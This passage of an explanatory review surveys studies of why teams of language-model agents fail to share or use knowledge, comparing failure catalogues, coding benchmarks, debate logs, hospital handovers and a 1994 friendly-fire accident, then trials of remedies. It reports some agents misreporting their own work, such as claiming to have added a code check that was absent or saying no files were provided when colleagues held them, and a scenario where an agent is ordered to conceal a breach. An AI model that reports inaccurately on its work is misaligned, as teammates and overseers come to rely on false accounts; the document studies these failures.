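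When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost never with more general prompts. However, "bicycle" isn't the only sensible answer, because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches".

The study is a pilot with ten scenarios and 90 games per model, and each model played only with itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the players' reasoning, which may have favoured its own style of reasoning.

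## Failures recorded in working teams of agents and people

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would know what and then watched whether the facts reached the rest of the team. Other researchers study records of a team's messages and actions to try to find out why its work went wrong. Few of them chose tasks in order to hide facts from anyone, so their records can show whether these failures also occur when a team is just trying to complete a task.

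### A catalogue of 14 failures

The best-known collection is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,642 logs, or *traces*, from seven frameworks. A framework is software that assigns roles to several agents and passes messages among them. In ChatDev, for example, the agents act as programmers, reviewers and testers at a small software company. The tasks were mostly programming and mathematics problems from existing benchmarks, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. The teams failed between 41% and 87% of the time, depending on the framework.

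Human readers labeled about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, then compared their labels and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. This produced MAST, a list of 14 failure types, which OpenAI's o1 then applied to the whole collection. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.88 among the human readers and 0.77 between o1 and the human readers.

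| Group | Failure types and their share of all labels |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step 15.7%; not knowing when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying a role 1.5% |
| Between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
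| Checking | Stopping too early 6.2%; missing, incomplete or incorrect checks, about 17% |

Withheld information is the rarest of the 14 failure types, at 0.80% in one of the paper's diagrams. Withheld information and ignored input together account for less than 3% of the labels. Someone who looked only at these two types would conclude that agents seldom fail because they know different things.

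An example from the collection shows why that conclusion would be hasty. A supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent can see that the username has to be a phone number but doesn't tell the supervisor, who keeps supplying the wrong details, never asks what format is needed, and gives up after several attempts. The phone agent withheld information, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. Both labels describe the same missing fact, but the second is eight times as common in the collection, and including it raises the share to almost 10%.

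The percentages are also shares of labels, and one run can have several labels. If a failed run typically had five labels, 0.85% of labels could mean that about 4% of failed runs involved withholding.

### How many failures turn on what a partner knows

Ishfaq and Melo went back to the same collection in August 2026 to look for failures that come from misjudging a partner. In their inventory, at least 632 traces, or 38% of the collection, had a label from the "between agents" group.

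They kept a trace only if it met four conditions:

1. A partner has a role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge that a reader can identify.
2. Another agent acts without taking it into account.
3. The trace contains enough evidence to say what the agent should have done.
4. The episode can be turned into a reasonably clear question with an answer.

In one case that passed, a Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor sent account passwords. In another, a program had to run at the same time every day. The scheduler's hour field takes only a whole number, but the coder thought the scheduler would accept a time written as hours and minutes. The tester checked the scheduling without first correcting the coder's mistake about the format.

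Only 39 of the 242 traces examined (16%) met all four conditions. Another 258 had already been set aside because they pair an assistant with a program that only runs its code and has no beliefs to misjudge. Including those traces lowers the share to 8%.

The share also varies so widely between teams that an average is of little use for judging any one of them. Of the 39 clear cases, 28 come from GPT-4o in the MetaGPT framework, where they make up more than half of the 53 traces. The same framework running CodeLlama produced none in 86 traces. ChatDev produced none in 13, because every trace was open to more than one reading, and the researchers stopped after those 13.

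The fourth condition makes 39 a low count. Another 21 traces were ambiguous, and a partner's knowledge may have mattered in some of those. However, the count depends on two readers whose agreement was tested on only 18 traces, of which they agreed on 17.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

In most of these frameworks, the software passes each agent's output to the next agent, which leaves little room for private information. The setup in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary software team. Two agents start with separate copies of the same code. Each gets a description of one feature to add and can't see its partner's description. They can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

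The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions change the same code and conflict when merged. The two agents share the goal of making both features work. For comparison, a single agent received both descriptions and built both features.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which both features passed their tests. All five models date from 2025.

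| Model | One agent, both features | Pair, no messages | Pair, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

On average, an agent working alone succeeded at 31.9% of the tasks, while two agents that could message each other succeeded at 17.1%, a loss of nearly half. Khatua and colleagues report the loss as 30%, 41% or about 50%, depending partly on which models they include and how they weight easy and hard tasks.

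The single agent is close to a full-information baseline, but unlike the pair, it never has to merge anything. To separate the effect of having full information from the effect of not merging, someone would have to show both feature descriptions to both members of a pair and still have them work on separate copies.

Talking made no significant difference to the agents' success, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. It did help them avoid editing the same lines. Under an ordinary merge, which fails whenever two edits conflict, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. But the researchers also used a merge that keeps both sides of a conflict, followed by a small model trained to clean up what was left. These repairs fixed the work of so many pairs that hadn't talked that the advantage disappeared.

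Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The early planners may have planned early because the division of work was obvious, but the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty.

Agents can agree on who edits which lines and still misunderstand each other's changes, as happened when two of them worked on a function for grouping items in a list. One had to add an option for treating capital and small letters as different, switched off by default. The other had to add an option for reversing the order. Their ten messages totaled more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off, but its partner later reported it as on, and neither noticed the mistake. By Khatua and colleagues' own account, both values appeared in the conversation, so the failure was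 in reading and checking the messages, although they present it as something the pair never discussed.

### Told, but not taken into account

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each one a main cause.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it weren't | 42% |
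| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | An agent left out information, gave no answer or was unclear | 26% |

Only the last of these failures resembles withheld information. In the most common kind, an agent received the information but did not act on it. In one case, an agent told its partner that it would call a function the partner was adding, and the partner told it exactly where the function would go. The first agent then worked as though the function would not exist, and the merge failed.

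Broken promises are harder to classify. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the code and had to rely on the report. The agent may have lacked the skill to finish the work, or lost track of it. Either way, the partner was left with a false belief about the code.

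The sample has only 50 runs, so the true share of communication failures could be between about 16% and 40%, and expectation failures could easily rank below commitment failures in a larger sample.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would be expected even if coordination got no worse. If each agent adds one feature, and features fail independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all four would pass 47% of the time. The remaining drop, from 47% to 30%, is a better estimate of how much the extra agents reduced success.

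### Files that a colleague had all along

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs with much newer models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Each agent works in its own sealed-off computer with private documents and tools, and can look up its colleagues in a directory. One agent leads the team and submits the final work.

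The agents act for different people or organisations, whose interests sometimes conflict. In one scenario, an agent has private orders to cover up the source of a security breach. Its silence is not a coordination failure, because it is following those orders. But 374 of the 488 scenarios are cooperative, and several of the 20 failure types that Shekkizhar and colleagues identify also occurred in the house where Ruth, Omar and Ines worked.

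Some lead agents never contacted anyone, although the directory was open to them. Whether a lead contacted colleagues depended mostly on how the task was worded. If the task named the colleague who held a missing document, the lead wrote to that colleague, but otherwise it often drafted without it. In one antitrust case, the lead reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a spreadsheet because nobody had provided them. Two colleagues in the directory had the files, but the lead hadn't asked either of them. Hidden profiles provide a quite different kind of evidence that agrees with this, since groups of GPT-4.1 agents did somewhat better on them once they knew that their information differed.

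Other leads did write to colleagues, but asked them to analyse documents that only the lead could open. One colleague replied that the contract was probably on the lead's own machine. Others answered from the short brief they had been given, without mentioning that they had never seen the document. Such a request ignores a partner's constraint and uses up a message on someone who can't act on it. Leads also handed in their work before replies had arrived, and did so more often in larger teams.

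An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities. One agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. Nobody questioned this, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a teammate's factual claim.

The study gives no rates for these failures. Software agents did much of the tagging, and people checked the most important cases. Each model ran mainly in its own maker's software. The study shows that these failures still happen with strong models from 2026, but it can't show whether they have become less common since MAST.

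### Why successful runs matter

A mistake in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure, because successful teams make mistakes too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is unusual in counting mistakes in both successful and failed runs.

Researchers studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and try again. The agents ran on open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. Of these 3,211 debates, 94.9% contained a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% contained a failure in how the agents reached consensus, such as agreeing too early.

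The first figure is less striking than it looks, because a group that debates for several rounds and still ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover.

The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful, because 91.2% of those contained at least one error as well.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
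| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful debates, so finding it in a log doesn't help a reader judge whether the group failed. Early agreement is much more informative because, if half of all debates fail, these figures imply that groups that agree too early fail 78% of the time, compared with 27% for other groups. Calculating these rates requires data on successful debates as well as failed ones.

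The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. A model labelled the successful debates without being told how they ended, while the procedure for labelling the failed ones included a summary of what had gone wrong. Knowing that a group was wrong makes it easier to say that it agreed too soon.

These debates also differ from most of the teams in this section because the agents start with the same question and usually the same facts. When Pitre and colleagues let agents look up evidence, the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. In those cases, no agent had the missing facts to begin with. The debates resemble hidden profiles in that an agent with the right answer can lose to a majority.

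### Comparing the counts

Read side by side, the shares of failure that involve unshared or unused knowledge range from under 1% to over 90%.

| Source | What the readers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Labels for withholding, out of all failure labels | 0.85% |
| Ishfaq and Melo | Clear cases of misjudging a partner, out of 242 traces with a failure between agents | 16% |
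| Khatua and colleagues | Failed runs caused mainly by poor communication | 26% |
| Khatua and colleagues | Failed runs caused mainly by ignoring what a partner had explained | 42% |
| Juneja and colleagues | Failed runs put down to epistemic coordination of any kind | 93% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. When every agent can read a mathematics problem in full, agents have little information to withhold. In CooperBench, each agent sees only half of the assignment, and the household tasks in EnactToM require facts from several agents. Scattered knowledge should cause a larger share of failures when more of the knowledge is scattered.

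The categories also differ in breadth. The 93% figure covers every kind of failure involving who knows what, possibly including some sabotage, while MAST divides similar failures among several narrow types.

An unsent message is harder to find in the logs than a false statement because there is nothing to quote. To notice the omission, a reader has to know what each agent had seen and who needed that information. Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 for the wider labelling of their failed runs, and required evidence from the conversation before blaming coordination. Without such evidence, they assumed that one agent had written bad code. This rule keeps speculation out, but it will also miss some pairs that failed because of something neither member mentioned.

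An automatic labeler's mistakes distort the counts of rare failure types most. If o1 wrongly labeled one trace in a hundred as withholding, it would add about 16 false cases to a collection of 1,642 traces. High agreement across all 14 types therefore does little to show that the count for the rarest type is accurate.

None of these figures can be treated as *the* rate of epistemic failure among agents. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) planted a known constraint in a team and traced where it disappeared, which required less interpretation. The constraint was most often lost where one agent had to merge what several others had sent.

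### Handing over patients

Hospitals face a similar problem several times a day, when a doctor finishing a shift has to tell the next one about a whole ward of patients. If the first doctor forgets something, the second may not find out until something goes wrong.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied handovers between trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They introduced a programme called I-PASS, named after the five things each handover should contain: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, plans for what might happen, and a *synthesis by the receiver*, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. This gives the departing doctor some evidence that the message has arrived, which is the second level of knowledge that Ruth lacked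 after writing to Omar. The trainees also had workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors who watched them.

Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme and then collected data for another six. The two data collection periods therefore covered the same months of the year, so the trainees had about the same amount of experience in both. Nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Doctors who didn't know which period a case came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm.

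| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that could have been prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, or about one fewer error for every 18 patients, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Handovers afterwards contained more of the important information but still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

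These figures are true rates, unlike those from the logs of failed agents, because the researchers counted every admission, including the many in which nothing went wrong. If the nurses had merely searched less thoroughly in the second period, unpreventable harm (the last row of the table) should have fallen too, but it hardly changed.

Every hospital introduced the programme, so there was no comparison group to show how far errors would have fallen anyway, for example because of other safety campaigns or because staff knew that researchers were counting. The nurses who searched the records almost certainly knew whether the programme had started. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

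The study counted errors of all kinds, without separating out those caused by a missing fact. Better handovers are the most likely reason errors fell, since handovers did improve. But the trainees had also been taught to work as a team, which could have prevented mistakes unrelated to handovers.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

A single accident can't show how often teams fail, but official investigators sometimes reconstruct who knew what in far more detail than any experiment. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Everyone involved was on the same side, and the helicopters were carrying officials of the coalition that the fighters were there to protect.

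An Air Force surveillance plane, an AWACS, was responsible for tracking friendly aircraft and warning them of others. One controller on board spoke to aircraft on their way to the zone, and another spoke to the fighters inside it. The Air Force's accident investigation board reported later that year that the helicopter crews had told the first controller that they were entering the zone and, later, where they were heading next. They stayed on that controller's radio frequency, as helicopters usually did, while the fighters used a different one.

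The fighter pilots expected to be the first friendly aircraft in the zone that morning. The lead pilot reported a radar contact to the AWACS, and the second controller answered that nothing was showing there. After another report a few minutes later, the controller confirmed a signal at that position. Nobody on the AWACS mentioned the Black Hawks. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used, and reported them as Hinds. The controller acknowledged the report, and the fighters fired.

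Withheld information is the easiest of the three failures to find. The AWACS crew knew that two Black Hawks were in the zone and had at least two clear chances to tell the fighter pilots. Nothing suggests that anyone kept quiet on purpose. The question went to a different controller from the one who had the information. The second fighter pilot also did not share his doubt. He had not positively identified the helicopters, but his radio call sounded like agreement.

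Several people also overlooked what the helicopter crews could do. The fighters sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft were supposed to answer with a particular code. The Black Hawks were set to the code for flights outside the zone, apparently because nobody had told their crews that a different one applied inside it. The fighter pilots mistook the lack of a correct answer for a sign of an enemy. A second, encrypted system also failed to give a steady friendly reply, for reasons the board could not establish. The helicopter crews couldn't hear the fighter pilots describing them because they were on another frequency.

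Whether any message was misrouted is more debatable. The helicopter crews correctly reported to their usual controller, but their report never reached the people who needed it. The fighter pilots are a better example of misrouting. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). It pointed out that pilots who met an unknown aircraft were supposed to report it to a senior officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack. The investigation board had not discussed this requirement in its report.

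Lack of skill also played a part. The pilots mistook two Black Hawks for Hinds, and better recognition would have saved the helicopters even if nobody had shared any information. One sentence from the AWACS crew would probably have made the pilots look again. The investigators could show that each lapse occurred, but they couldn't test what would have happened without one of them.

They were also studying the one morning that ended in disaster. The operation had been running for about three years, and helicopters and fighters had routinely used different frequencies in the zone. Nobody counted the days when a controller forgot to mention a helicopter and the pilots recognised it anyway.

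## Trials of remedies

Researchers can test a remedy by having experimental teams do the same task with and without a single change. If the change helps, that is also evidence about what was going wrong. Real events, such as those over northern Iraq, can't be rerun to see whether one more radio call would have changed the outcome.

### Asking, offering and checking

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the kinds of message that a pair of agents could send. The agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must sort objects into four corner bins, but each can reach only the two bins on its own side. Each holds some of the clues, such as a rule that two objects belong in the same bin, and doesn't know which clues its partner holds. On its turn, an agent can move an object, offer a clue or ask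 for one.

In half of the trials, software checked each move. The agent generated four possible moves, and the software picked the first that was physically possible, didn't repeat an earlier message and fitted the clues the agent had so far. The software also combined clues, so if A and B belonged in the same row, and so did B and C, it inferred that A and C did too.

The table gives the percentage of 300 new games solved by pairs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that the researchers had trained on example games.

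| What both agents could do | No checker | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Offer and request clues | 58.7 | 89.3 |
| Request clues, and answer requests | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Offer clues only | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Neither, and no written reasoning before a move | 84.7 | 94.3 |

Among the pairs that could communicate, those that could both offer and request did best, though without the checker their lead over the request-only pairs could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the model. With the checker, request-only pairs of the older Llama 3 solved 82.3% of games, compared with 70.0% for pairs that could do both.

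Offering information is harder than asking for it because the sender has to guess what its partner lacks. Without the checker, 79% of the clues that offer-only agents shared were redundant, compared with under 1% in request-only pairs.

Mismatched partners did worse. Peng and colleagues paired an agent that could offer clues but not ask for them with one that could ask for clues but share its own only when asked. The second agent therefore never shared its clues, and the pair solved 41.0% of games even with the checker.

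The checker raised success by about 10 to 40 percentage points in every matched comparison. But it does some of the agents' deduction for them, so the gain doesn't come from better communication alone.

### Why silent pairs succeeded

The agents in the last row of the table exchanged nothing, yet without the checker they solved far more games than any pair that talked. This is not necessarily evidence against talking, since Peng and colleagues attribute it to guessing and to repeating patterns of moves that had often worked in training. Guessing could work because a wrong placement used up a turn but didn't end the game, and there were only four bins to try. Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, solved only 34.7% of games in the same silent condition, so guessing didn't work for every model.

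The researchers then had 30 people play 12 games each with Llama agents that used the checker. People solved 91.1% of games with the silent agent and 92.2% with the one that could offer and request, in about 19 steps either way. But games with the silent agent had 3.64 rejected placements on average, compared with 1.92 with the other, and people found the silent agent the most confusing. They also sent it about three messages a game, although it never answered.

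If wrong guesses carry little penalty, a success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether partners pooled their facts. In another example, the silent household pairs that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested completed more tasks than the talking ones. To measure communication, an experimenter has to count wrong guesses or penalize them.

### Sending a proposal and its uncertainty

Sometimes an agent can't pass on everything it has seen, or its partner can't use it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson and colleagues had partners with incomplete maps of a maze discuss the route in ordinary language. Pairs of different models often did better when the stronger one spoke first. Letting it lead for a while before handing over to the weaker one closed much of the gap, though some of that gain may come from the stronger model doing more of the work.

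The follow-up by Shi and colleagues changed the content of the messages instead. In one version, an agent sends only the move it thinks best. In another, it sends a probability for each possible move.

An example adapted from their paper shows why the probabilities can matter. Alice and Bob must go either down or right. Going down leads to two doors and is correct if at least one is open. Otherwise, going right is correct. Alice can see one door and Bob the other.

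| Alice's door | Bob's door | Probability | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 30% | Down |
| Open | Closed | 30% | Down |
| Closed | Open | 30% | Down |
| Closed | Closed | 10% | Right |

If Alice's door is open, she is certain down is correct. If it is closed, only the last two rows remain, and down is correct with probability 30/(30 + 10) = 75%. She proposes going down in both cases, so Bob learns nothing about her door from her proposal. Bob's proposal is just as uninformative. They always go down, and they are right 90% of the time.

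Now suppose that Alice sends her probability too. If she sends 75%, Bob can work out that her door is closed. If his is also closed, he knows that they must go right, and the pair is always correct. Each of them alone was 75% confident in going down, so averaging their probabilities would have given 75% and the wrong move. Bob has to reason about why Alice is unsure.

Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for longer chains of clues. In their example with three clues, two agents that exchange only proposals keep repeating the first speaker's choice, which differs from a fully informed agent's choice a quarter of the time. In those cases the better option is right only 55% of the time, so the pair's overall accuracy falls only from 72.5% to 70%.

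The method depends on people reporting probabilities that vary with what they see. If Alice always writes 90% when her door is closed, Bob can still learn to read 90% as "closed", but he can learn nothing from her number if she writes 95% whatever she sees.

Language models needed their stated probabilities corrected before sharing them helped much. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on 30 mazes. Sending probabilities worked only slightly better than sending proposed moves for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes with known solutions to adjust each stated probability, taking the partner's previous message into account. After four rounds, the adjusted probabilities had at least doubled every model's success rate.

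Much of that improvement may have little to do with uncertainty. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better.

Longer messages did not solve the problem. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's whole answer, including the reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the full map. A short message that an agent's partner can use may be more helpful than a complete one.

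### Agreeing on a code

Unlike Alice and Bob, who could rely on numbers meaning the same thing to both of them, the team in *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) has to invent part of its language during the task. Three agents must defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire, and one wrong cut ends the game.

| Agent | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | See the bomb, speak and gesture | Hear, or touch the bomb |
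| Mute | Read the manual, hear and gesture | Speak, or see or touch the bomb |
| Blind | Cut wires, hear Deaf, speak and gesture | See the bomb's colours or anyone's gestures |

Deaf describes the bomb aloud. Mute looks up the answer and gestures it to Deaf, who tells Blind which wire to cut. The gestures come from 42 hand symbols with no agreed meaning, so Mute can't get the answer to Deaf until they share a code.

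Seven models defused 49% of the bombs overall, ranging from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. One copy of GPT-5.6-Luna with all the views, the manual and the cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 41% for a team of three.

Teams invented codes of very different speeds. Teams with the slowest code used one gesture for yes and another for no, and asked about one wire per round. One of these teams ran out of its 16 rounds on a five-wire bomb. The most common code gave each wire its own symbol, so an answer took a single gesture. One team's Mute began gesturing in Morse code without proposing it first, and Deaf recognised it. Both already had this convention from training, just as language models seem to have learned Hanabi conventions.

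The trial part of the study tested whether advice would help GPT-5.6-Luna teams form a code. Each version ran on the same 216 games.

| Advice | Bombs defused | Ran out of time | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 66 | 62 |
| General principles | 40.7% | 64 | 64 |
| A description of what the team needs | 30.1% | 115 | 36 |
| A step-by-step procedure | 20.8% | 134 | 37 |

The most explicit advice, which prescribed a procedure, halved the success rate. Teams made fewer fatal mistakes, but twice as many ran out of time, possibly because the procedure leads teams towards the slowest kind of code. Under the procedure, the other two agents wait until Deaf has invented a code, and the team starts with signs for yes, no, hold and done, adding more only when a message won't fit. Li, An and Du point out that they tried the procedure on only one model, and that their test can't show whether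 the problem was its design or a general disadvantage of imposing any procedure.

More time to reason helped much more than any advice. Qwen-3.8-Flash defused 20.4% of bombs with extended reasoning off, 30.6% with a limited amount and 59.7% with no limit.

### A leader, a priority list and a blocked order

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, each agent works for a different person and all of them draw on one limited resource. The agents only partly share a goal, because the people want different things and can't all have them. The study mainly compares these teams with a single agent that serves everyone. The single agent sees all the requests, but it also has no rival, so its lead over a team can't be attributed entirely to scattered knowledge.

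In one setting, four to sixteen researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some trials only the leader could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Both kinds of leader raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. But the leader also had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to divide it equally. Neither the ordinary team nor the single agent had those instructions, so they may account for part of the gain.

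A second setting separates the two effects better. Four programmers each want a correction included in a software release, but the test machines can't check all the corrections in time. The table shows results for the hardest version, which has one machine, as percentages of the value of the best possible plan.

| Change to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 55 |
| A leader with no guidance | 38 | 44 |
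| Every agent knows the priority order | 97 | 67 |
| The same, and agents are told to drop the last item | 83 | 95 |
| A leader who drops the last item, and everyone knows the order | 95 | 96 |

A leader with no guidance made things worse, while a stated order of priority helped with or without a leader. The agents had not known this order, so the remedy works partly by supplying missing knowledge. Each version with a stated order ran only four or five times, so the differences among them are unreliable.

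The third remedy concerns messages that arrive but go unread. Agents fill a shared food order or book a trip together, and one person has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But only 47–67% of those runs had the message in that agent's working text by the time it acted. Agents with the request in their working text honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for the others.

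The researchers reran failed attempts with different changes. The table gives the percentage that now honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |

Nearly half of Opus 5's failures disappeared on a second attempt with no remedy, as the first row shows. Compared with rerunning without a remedy, the block fixed about 28 more failures in every hundred for Opus 5 and 32 more for Sonnet 5. A leader made no real difference, presumably because a leader can also place an order without reading its messages. The researchers reran only failures, so the trial can't show whether the block would disrupt orders that had been going well.

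Better communication isn't always what a team needs. In the fourth setting, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a full clinic. When the facts about a patient came in over several calls, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed the deadline. Instructions that included a rule against putting off urgent patients raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

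### A facilitator for human groups

A person chairing a meeting can ask quiet members to speak before the group decides. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this. They randomly assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, each with five decision makers, and gave every group a hidden-profile task about choosing a city for a sporting event.

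Some groups had no help, and some received a single message encouraging them to share. Others had a facilitator throughout, either GPT-4o or a sixth person. The facilitators received no facts about the cities, so they could guide the discussion but not supply the answer.

Groups shared more information when GPT-4o acted as facilitator, mainly because it drew out the members who would otherwise have contributed least. People's opinions of the task and the group barely worsened. But neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final decisions.

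A remedy can make a discussion more informative without improving the decision. In the probability model of the 1985 student election, the best candidate overtakes the tempting one only when each member mentions about two thirds of what they know. A facilitator who raised that share from 30% to 50% would make the discussion much more informative, but the group would still choose the wrong candidate. Faulmüller and colleagues found that first impressions are a further obstacle, even when every fact comes out.

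A facilitator who doesn't know the facts can see who is quiet, but not which fact is missing. Forced disclosure, which worked well for language models, didn't depend on anyone noticing that a fact was missing.

### Matching remedies to failures

The best-tested remedies are for withheld information. When agents start with short lists of true facts, making them share everything at once has produced the largest gains. When that would take too many messages, letting agents ask for the facts they lack is a reasonable substitute, at least for small models in the table game. The protocol and the bonus in the company game also raised output, though perhaps not by increasing sharing. If a fact has been sent but nobody has read it, blocking the next step until someone does takes little effort and seems effective. The repeat-back step in I-PASS is a similar precaution for doctors.

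The evidence on remedies for misrouted messages is less direct. The holder of a fact learns from a request who needs it and what they need, which probably explains why request-only agents sent so few redundant clues. Coaching in the workplace scenarios reduced the number of secrets that reached the wrong colleagues. Rejecting an undeliverable message is not enough by itself. *Sanzaru* rejected such messages and notified the sender, but agents still tried to speak to Deaf or gesture to Blind in 19% of lost games and 11% of won ones.

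Remedies so far are weakest for agents that ignore their partners' constraints. Every agent in *Sanzaru* had a list of what its teammates could and couldn't do. By Claude Opus 5's classification, an agent in 67% of the lost games still relied on a teammate for something that teammate couldn't do, such as Mute reading a rule aloud. The step-by-step procedure repeated who could hear and see whom, and teams that received it did worse. Practice may help, since a small model trained on Hanabi stopped treating its partner's cards as visible to the partner. The checker in the table game made most kinds of physically impossible move less common but didn't eliminate them, and it considered only the limits of the agent making the move. Nobody seems to have tested extending the checker to compare each request with the recipient's limits before the request is sent.
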